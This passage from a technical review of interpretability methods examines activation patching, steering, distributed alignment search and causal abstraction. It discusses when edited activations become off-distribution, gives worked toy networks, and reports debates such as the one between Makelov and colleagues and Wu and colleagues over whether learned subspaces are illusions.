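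Csordás and colleagues tested how a disturbance affects later tokens through stored activations. They skipped a layer for every token up to a random position in a fixed text, and measured changes only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Because the text was fixed, the experiment excluded effects through token choice. If the model were writing the text, skipping a late layer could still change one word and therefore everything after it.

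In Lindsey's experiment with the forced word "bread", adding a vector before the word changed the model's later answer. The text was the same with or without the vector, so the effect must have come through attention to the edited positions.

### Recurrent networks and two halves of a mouse's brain

A basic recurrent network keeps one state, h, and updates it with each new input, instead of storing keys and values for past tokens. An edit to h therefore lasts only if the updates preserve it. If the update is h_next = 0.5h + x, a disturbance of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 after ten tokens, as it did over ten layers in the table above, but if it is h_next = h + x, the disturbance stays at 1 indefinitely.

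Some networks reuse a layer several times before answering, and researchers can stop them early to see how much the extra steps help. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied a recursive language model in which stopping after one step instead of eight raised the loss by 1.43. Repeating the first step instead of stopping there reduced that increase by 0.68, or nearly half. That part of the increase came from stopping early, not from missing the later steps, probably because the output layer received a state unlike its usual inputs. The checkpoint was undertrained, and a recurrent model trained with varying numbers of steps behaved very differently.

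The brain is recurrent too. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment that Li and others published in 2016 on a region of motor cortex in mice. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of this region show activity that predicts the coming movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Li and others concluded that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

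Two coupled units behave in the same way. Suppose both start at 1 and update by

```
a_next = max(a, b),    b_next = max(a, b)

a silenced:       (0, 1)  →  (1, 1)
both silenced:    (0, 0)  →  (0, 0)
```

Recording both units during and after the edit that silences a shows that a changed and b restored it, and silencing both shows that the recovery depended on b. Recording only the final state after silencing a would make a seem uninvolved. In a transformer, the stored keys and values of unedited tokens could play a similar role to b, since later tokens can still read information from them after an edit has removed it elsewhere. In self-repair within one forward pass, by contrast, the edited activation itself doesn't recover.

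### Repeating an edit at different stages of training

All these experiments follow activations in a network with fixed weights, so we can't use them to learn how training produced those weights. For example, Llama 3's attention sink depends on three coordinates, but we can't tell from this when in training the sink began to depend on them, or whether it existed before then.

If developers saved copies of a model during training, researchers can make the same edit in each copy and compare the effects. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this method to study how the effects of skipping blocks change during pretraining. Researchers should use the same inputs for every copy but compute replacement values separately for each, because an average from the finished model may be very unusual for an early copy. Some edits cannot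 be made in early copies because the feature to be edited has not yet appeared. In DINOv2, for example, the outliers appeared only after a third of training, so earlier copies had none to move to a register.

Measurements without an edit can suggest which copies of a model saved during training to compare. The Llama study measured attention in 13 such copies of Pythia-410M. In 202 of 213 heads with strong damping, the sink appeared before the damping or together with it. This order is compatible with sinks causing the damping, but something else that developed at the same time could have caused both. Removing the sink in each copy would show whether the damping depended on it at that stage, and therefore when the dependence appeared. It would not show which training examples or weight updates produced the dependence.

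## Edited states the network never produces by itself

Editing an activation, like deleting pixels in Hooker and colleagues' tests, can give later layers values unlike any they received in training. Researchers call this an off-distribution state. The output may then show only what the network can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary inputs. Even a mixture of two natural activations can be unnatural, so inserting an average or a value from another input can also cause this problem, though it looks safer than inserting zero.

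### Two natural states that combine into an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a disc. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. A researcher combines the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another:

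```
source   (1, 0)     distance from the centre: 1
target   (0, 1)     distance from the centre: 1
edited   (1, 1)     distance from the centre: √(1² + 1²) = 1.41
```

Swapping one coordinate between two natural activations can combine values that each occur naturally but never occur together. If the natural activations fill a disc evenly, about one random swap in ten lands outside it. Grant and colleagues show that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box aligned with the coordinates keeps every swap inside. This is because repeated swaps can produce any combination of the values each coordinate takes, and if all these combinations lie inside the shape, the shape is a box.

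Replacing a component's whole activation with its activation on another input inserts a value the component does compute. But the rest of the network is processing a different input, so the combined state may be one that no single input produces. This can happen when a researcher restores a clean activation in a corrupted run.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. Prompts are discrete and activations vary continuously, so even a random shift of one part in a million would almost surely miss every natural activation. Whether a prompt could produce the exact edited state therefore matters less than how far that state is from natural ones and whether the difference affects later layers.

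### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of edit in language models. Two of them are adding the difference between two averages and replacing an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction. The third is distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps part of an activation and learns which part to swap:

1. The researcher proposes a simple program that might describe the network's computation, with a variable such as "which name comes first".
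2. A matrix expresses the activation in new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to carry the variable.
3. DAS replaces those few coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back, and lets the network finish.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix, with the network's weights frozen, until the output matches what the program would return if the variable had the other input's value.

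The researcher then measures how often the outputs match on new pairs of inputs, a score called interchange accuracy. If DAS learns a single direction v of length one, the swap is

```
h' = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v
```

Grant and colleagues tested mean differences on 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama 3 8B, 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same model, and 1,000 DAS swaps from a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which pairs the points of two sets so that the average distance between paired points is as small as possible, and takes that average. The baseline was the distance between natural activations and the natural ones that the edits were meant to imitate. All three kinds of edit exceeded this baseline. The reconstructions did so through reconstruction error alone, since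 nobody had changed a feature.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is more reassuring. In Gemma 3, steering, patching and noise left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. Among pairs of natural activations at the same positions, the middle 90% had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The edited lengths fall within the natural range, but the similarities may not, since any between 0.99 and 0.997 would be below it. A few very large coordinates can also keep cosine similarity near 1 even when the other coordinates change a lot. A comparison between token positions is better evidence. Edits moved activations about equally far at different positions, but the effect on the model's behaviour was specific to one of them.

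### Harmless differences

Some unnatural activations have the same effect on later layers as natural ones. If the next layer computes only h1 + h2, adding 3 to h1 and subtracting 3 from h2 doesn't change its output, however unusual the edited activations are. In general, adding a vector v to the activations h doesn't change their product with a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

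Grant and colleagues give a nonlinear example in which later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate b. Suppose b is usually 5 when another coordinate, a, is high, and 2 when a is low. Setting b to 2 while a is high creates a new combination, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. Adding 3 to h1 and subtracting 3 from h2 is harmless if the claim is about their sum, but not if it is about what h1 contributes by itself.

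*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards natural ones, and that steering works by moving an activation from one region of attraction to another. If so, many small disturbances would be harmless. But *Chaos in reason* found that later differences grew in proportion to the initial difference, with no sign of a threshold, so this correction may not apply to every model or disturbance.

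### Switching on an unused unit

A harmful edit can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network they constructed, which classifies an input as "class A" if the outputs of its three units sum to more than zero.

```
unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
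```

Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds this vector to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
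| Edited (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both answers to class A, so it seems to work if we look only at the answers. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it acts through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class A activation. But for (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation.

The edit can also change behaviour that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal v from the context:

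```
score A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5·unit 3
score B = 0.25
score C = unit 3 + v − 1
```

The network gives the answer with the highest score, choosing A if A and B tie. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5, so the network answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, it answers C only when v is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would think the edit worked exactly as intended.

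### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS to remedy this. For each swap, they average the natural activations from inputs where the program's variables have the values the swap should produce. They then penalise the edited activation's distance from this average. Training still changes only the matrix that defines the swap.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, with a small weight on the penalty, edited activations moved closer to natural ones and interchange accuracy didn't fall. The dataset contained few suitable target activations, so obtaining them required generating extra inputs.

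Their other tests used artificial activations with ten classes, two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. They trained the swap with a version of the penalty that covers only the meaningful coordinates, and without the usual loss on the output. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 0.997 to 0.9988. The penalty also helped when they trained the swap on one group of classes and tested it on a group with different spacing. Over 30 training runs, distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. But the runs used three different training objectives, which may explain part of this relationship.

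Grant and colleagues acknowledge that edited activations might still switch on an unused pathway after being moved closer to natural ones. Using an average as the target adds another risk. In the three-unit network, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero at that average, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

Steering can stay closer to natural activations too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days lie on a circle, a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside, where no day's activations lie. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations gave outputs more like the unedited model's than steering in a straight line did. *Learning a Generative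 Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model on activations and uses it to keep steered activations realistic.

### Swapping along a misleading direction

DAS searches for a direction that changes the output, so it can find one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when one coordinate, c, varies between inputs but doesn't influence the output, and another, d, would influence the output but is zero on every natural input.

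```
source (c, d) = ( 1, 0)
target (c, d) = (−1, 0)

swap c only:                ( 1, 0)     output unchanged
swap d only:                (−1, 0)     output unchanged
swap along the diagonal:    ( 0, 1)     output changes
```

The diagonal direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's projection onto it is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so the swap adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the target. The two inputs differ only in c, but the swap also changes d and so activates a pathway that is normally idle.

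Makelov and colleagues also give a network in which this looks exactly like the real mechanism. Its hidden units are h = (x, 0, x) and its output is y = 2·h2 + h3, so y = x and the signal passes through h3. To make the output 5 when x = 1, a researcher can swap in the value of h3 from x = 5, which gives (1, 0, 5). Swapping in the component along the diagonal of h1 and h2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5.

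An MLP can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 output coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search MLP 8 for a direction that encodes the position of the names in the indirect-object task. MLP 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. They removed the part of the learned direction that can't affect the MLP's output. For the residual stream, they removed the part that can't affect the name movers' queries.

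| Swapped from the other sentence | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

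A fall of more than 100% means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. In MLP 8, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

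They found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL answer a question about one landmark's location with the location of another. They also showed that such a swap corresponds to a small change to the MLP's weights, so it may be possible to edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't store it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information, and that a faithful direction can also have a part that doesn't affect the output.

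Their example is h3 in the network above. Removing the ineffective part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so even h3 would count as an illusion under the test. But Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length one, and this vector has length 0.45. Rescaled to length one, it moves the output to 5. Removing the ineffective part of the diagonal of h1 and h2 leaves a vector pointing the same way, so it gives the same result. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because the output is a single number. This limitation doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 coordinates.

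Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of flipped predictions as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. But GPT-2 usually starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces them to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to such a signal, and three effects of this size would together change the prediction.

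Their criticism of the landmark experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may only have found a direction that produces the other fact's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, where the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree that the residual stream carries the position of the names and that this MLP contributes little. They disagree about what the MLP direction means. Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no accepted definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example of such cancellation:

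```
y = h1 − h2 + (h3 + h4)/2          h1 = h2 on every natural input

source (3, 3, −1, −1)                     y = −1
target (1, 1, 1, 1)                       y = 1
h2 swapped from the source (1, 3, 1, 1)   y = −1
```

The swap gives the source's output even though h1 and h2 always cancel on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in so many layers, and the result with random weights supports this view.

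Researchers disagree partly about what they want to explain. The MLP direction shows what GPT-2's weights can do, but it doesn't necessarily show how GPT-2 normally finds the name. In the three-unit network, both (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) are unnatural, because h1 and h3 are always equal on natural inputs. The mismatch in (1, 0, 5) is harmless because h1 doesn't affect the output. In (3, 2, 1), the effect depends on h2 being 2, which never happens on natural inputs.

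Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice about the residual stream, and chooses parts of the activation that vary independently instead of those with the largest effect. Like the coordinates of the box, independent parts can combine more freely without producing unnatural states.

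### Checking an edit

Researchers can run several checks, each of which detects a different problem:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | an edited activation unlike the sampled ones | a small shift to which later layers are very sensitive |
| Milder edits | an effect that appears only beyond some strength | an unused pathway that responds gradually |
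| Several replacement values | an effect specific to one value, such as zero | a problem common to all the values |
| Random edits of the same size | general damage | a pathway that only the chosen direction activates |
| Other outputs and contexts | side effects outside the main test | side effects in contexts nobody tried |

The distance between an edited activation and natural ones should be measured relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction. A shift of 1 is small along a direction where they typically vary by 10, but large where they vary by 0.1. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for this variation, and treats an activation as natural if its distance is below the 95th percentile for the reference activations.

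Milder edits help in the three-unit network. Unit 3 switches on only when the researcher adds more than two thirds of the mean difference to (0, 0, 1, 0), so the effect is absent at half strength. But half of the diagonal swap gives (c, d) = (−0.5, 0.5), and d still affects the output. An effect that shrinks smoothly as the edit weakens can therefore come from an unused pathway. Xu and colleagues assume in their model that output quality falls steadily as steering moves activations away from natural ones.

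An edit that fails a check may still support the researcher's conclusion. For example, the state (1, 0, 5) is unnatural, but swapping h3 correctly identifies the unit that carries the signal.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that an edit is natural either, because researchers can only compare it with a sample of activations, in the contexts they try, using the measures they choose. *In-Distribution Steering*, for example, keeps only the directions in which activations vary most before measuring distance. In the example with c and d, this would discard d, which is always zero on natural inputs. The edited state (0, 1) would become c = 0, which is the average of the natural values −1 and 1. Its distance from that average would be zero, so the check would rate it as more typical than any natural activation.

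## From a measured effect to an explanation of the computation

An edit can pass every check for naturalness without showing what the edited component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the network's behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and different roles can produce the same measured effect.

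### Two networks with the same ablation results

Both of the networks below take two numbers, a and b, and output the larger one. Each has a unit u.

```
network 1:   u = max(a − b, 0)               y = b + u
network 2:   u = 1 if a > b, otherwise 0     y = b + u·(a − b)
```

In network 1, u carries the amount by which a exceeds b. In network 2, u is a switch, and the amount reaches the output by another route. These edits are all made on the input a = 5, b = 2:

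| Edit | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| u set to zero | 2 | 2 |
| u halved | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| u taken from the input a = 9, b = 1 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 1·3 = 5 |

Multiplying u by any constant has the same effect in both networks on every input, so even measuring the effect at every strength couldn't tell the networks apart. The swap does tell them apart, because the amount differs between the two inputs while the switch is on in both.

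Hu and colleagues advise researchers to write down the operation they think a component performs, then use it to predict where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same. For example, if u is a switch, swapping in its value from any other input with a > b should change nothing. The same would be true if the network ignored u, but zeroing u has already ruled that out.

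### Hypotheses as small programs

Causal abstraction turns this advice into a formal test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply it to the question of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. The hypothesis is a small program, and each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network. For every allowed edit, the following must hold:

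```
translate(network after the edit) = program after the matching edit
```

In practice, most of the edits are interchange interventions, which swap values between two inputs, and researchers compare only the final outputs. Interchange accuracy, described earlier, is the share of swaps on which the program and the network give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how closely a program approximates a network.

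Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two first:

```
s = a + b
y = s + c
```

On the input (1, 2, 3), both program and network output 6. On a second input, (4, 5, 7), the program's s is 9. Inserting this value into the program's run on the first input gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher now swaps an activation in the network between the same two inputs. The result depends on what that activation carries:

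| What the swapped activation carries | Network's output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |

Only a + b gives 12, but the researcher needs to test many pairs of inputs because a single pair can be misleading. If the second input were (4, 5, 6), swapping b + c would also give 1 + 11 = 12, because a and c would both have risen by 3.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network computes a + b as a separate step. Suppose a layer holds a, b and c in three separate units and the output is their sum. If the units hold (1, 2, 3), swapping in 4 and 5 for the first two gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the hypothesis passes. It also passes if we swap only along the single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which again turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3). Programs that first add b and c, or a and c, would pass at this layer too.

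At a later layer that holds only a + b and c, the results differ:

| Intermediate value in the program | Layer holding a, b and c | Layer holding a + b and c |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | passes | passes |
| b + c | passes | fails |
| a + c | passes | fails |

A swap passes the test for b + c only if it brings in b and c from the second input and keeps a from the first. The later layer no longer has separate values for a and b, so no swap there can do this for every pair of inputs. The evidence that the network has added a and b by this layer comes from the failure of the rival programs, so a researcher who tests only the favoured program would miss it.

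A variable can also correspond to several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. For the first pair, one neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and another ReLU(x2 − x1). Either neuron alone can be zero when the objects differ, but both are zero only when the objects match, so the two together represent whether the objects are the same. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no such grouping of neurons, but they did find the program's variables after rotating the coordinates of a layer, as the subspace searches described earlier do.

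### Networks whose program is known

Researchers can check a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler, turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead trains a network to make its internal structure match a chosen program. The transformers in InterpBench, a collection of test networks, are trained in a similar way on programs written for Tracr, so their weights look more like learned weights than Tracr's do.

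Compiled networks may be easier to analyse than ordinary ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the network in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench's repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

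The reason is that Tracr gives each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Effects can interact only when an operation that reads the edited variable also reads something else that changed, for instance when it compares two counts; otherwise they add up.

In those 99 programs, then, restoring and corrupting a component give practically the same score, but they give widely different scores for GPT-2 small's name movers. A method could do well on compiled programs without being tested on backup heads or on components that matter only in combination with others. Failure on compiled programs would be more informative than success, because a method that can't handle purely additive effects is unlikely to do better in GPT-2.

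In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods, mostly on ordinary language models. Gradient-based attribution and learned masks were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was best at locating a program's variable, a task on which features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Nobody knows the full mechanism of these models, so a high score mostly means that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, or that swapping activations has the effects expected from a proposed program. More than one explanation can meet either standard.

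### Many explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

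They searched in two directions:

- They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, keeping every labelling consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- They took two candidate programs and looked for neurons that matched the programs' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, and both programs had some.

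The 159 matches are the stronger result because they passed the swap tests, which the labellings did not have to pass. Some of the matches may still be true together. Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two sets of neurons as a conflict, but if one layer copies a value to the next, both layers contain it. Apart from added noise, XOR also has only four inputs, so a wrong program has few chances to fail.

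Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding gates beyond four didn't reduce it significantly further. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this isn't much evidence about large models.

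Several explanations can be equally good if they only have to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But a rival program with a perfect score is a serious problem for the claim that this network computes "a or b" before anything else. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, so choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. They suggest requiring a causal reason for every component the explanation leaves out, and checking each explanation by several criteria.

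Rival explanations can propose different programs, or the same program in different parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and a program under all corresponding edits does not determine where the network represents each variable. Some claims may therefore hold only at a more abstract level. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether two models share an explanation without first working out what it is.

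### Alignments flexible enough to fit almost anything

The translation between network and program can do some of the work itself. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit for the task with two pairs. It computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer, straight from all four objects. It never compares the second pair separately. But we can define two new variables:

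```
B1 = D1
B2 = 1 if D1 equals D2, otherwise 0
```

If the first pair matches and the final answer is no, then D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. This makes B2 = 0, which is correct because the second pair doesn't match. Changing B2 to 1 and keeping B1 at 1 means setting D2 to 1, so the answer becomes yes. A program that compares each pair and then compares the results would give the same answer, and in the new variables the circuit behaves exactly like that program.

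Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the translation can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any network matches any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
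- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible translation can identify the inputs involved in a swap and then set the network to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The theorem does not apply to the layer that holds only a + b and c, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations there. Transformers rarely discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues show that with random starting weights and unlimited numerical precision, different inputs almost surely produce different activations.

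They also tested how easily such translations can be learned, using the task of completing "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" and a program whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. The translation was an invertible neural network, trained while the language model's weights stayed frozen. It reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the trained translation must have supplied most of the computation. When the translation could only rotate the activations, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose over the course of that model's training, roughly matching its growing ability at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end.

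Flexible translations can also hide differences that simpler ones reveal. In a small network trained to compare pairs, rotations found the program's variables easily in the first two layers but much less well in the third. Flexible translations removed this drop, but even a random network scored over 80% with them. A perfect score from a flexible translation is therefore weak evidence about the network unless the same procedure fails on a suitable control, such as a copy with random weights.

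Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. In their view, a network that matches a program under some translation implements it in a minimal sense, and the match gives a researcher control over the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs. They cite a study in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two others when the prices are in Turkish lira.

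One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The flexible translation scored poorly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. But their perfect scores on random models also came from held-out examples, so testing on more sentences like the training ones isn't enough. The test sentences have to differ from the training sentences in a way that the proposed program treats as irrelevant, such as using new names.

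Allowing only linear translations doesn't remove the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Another coordinate records the subject's gender, which has no effect on the verb. With invented numbers:

```
(gender, number)          gender: man −3, woman 3       number: singular −1, plural 1

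"the man ..."             (−3, −1)      verb: is
"the woman ..."           ( 3, −1)      verb: is

man's activation, with its component along (1, 1)/√2 taken from the woman's:
                          ( 0,  2)      verb: are
```

The swap changes the verb by using the difference in gender to move the number coordinate, so it can wrongly suggest that gender controls the verb. The diagonal swap discussed earlier was similarly misleading, but it changed the output through a coordinate that was zero on every ordinary input. The model uses number all the time, so looking for a normally idle pathway wouldn't expose the mistake here.

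This program is easy to reject because the unedited model writes "is" after "the woman". A false program that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs would be harder to reject. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues report that DAS finds features that support such programs in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching a program under edits is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

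### Where patching finds a fact and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that patching results gave almost no guidance about which layer's weights to edit to change a fact. For each layer, they compared how well restoring its activations recovered a fact with how well editing its weights replaced the fact. Weight edits could succeed in layers other than those that patching identified. If patching located where a model stores a fact, one would expect the layers it identified to be the best ones to edit.

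A network with two steps shows how this can happen. The first step looks up a landmark's city, and the second copies it to the output:

```
step 1:   u = city of the landmark     (Eiffel Tower → Paris, Louvre → Paris)
step 2:   v = u                        (v is the answer)
```

Restoring either u or v in a corrupted run brings back "Paris". Changing the weights of step 2 so that Paris becomes Rome makes the network answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, even though step 1 stores the tower's location. The edit also changes the answer for the Louvre, which shows that step 2 treats Paris the same way for both landmarks. In a transformer, the residual stream may still contain the landmark's name at the later step, so an edit there could change the answer for the Eiffel Tower alone.

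The result of Hase and colleagues therefore counts against using patching to choose which layer to edit. It also means that a successful weight edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Makelov and colleagues' finding that a small weight change can reproduce a misleading swap is another reason not to draw that conclusion. Hase and colleagues' result doesn't show that the patching measurements were wrong, however. If restoring an activation brings back the answer, that activation did carry what the rest of the network needed in that run.

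Patching and weight edits can disagree even about a single component. In a simple model where contributions add up, Khemais shows that patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Removing the component through its weights changes the output by its whole contribution on the current input. Neither change limits the size of the other. Suppose the network answers yes when the sum of two contributions is positive:

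```
current input       (−1) + (−1) = −2     no
other input           2  +   2  =  4     yes

patch the first       2  + (−1) =  1     yes
remove the first      0  + (−1) = −1     no
```

Patching either component reverses the answer, but removing either one does not change it. Neither component behaves differently when the other is removed, so this is not self-repair.

Khemais also tested the additive model on small trained transformers, using 39 combinations of weight ablations. The additive model predicted the edited network's behaviour better where interactions were weaker, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between interaction size and prediction accuracy. In the first 14 combinations, a threshold seemed to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, but it disappeared when he added the other 25. Since there is no reliable cutoff, a researcher who wants to know what a weight edit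 will do has to make the edit and measure its effects, including those on facts that should stay the same.
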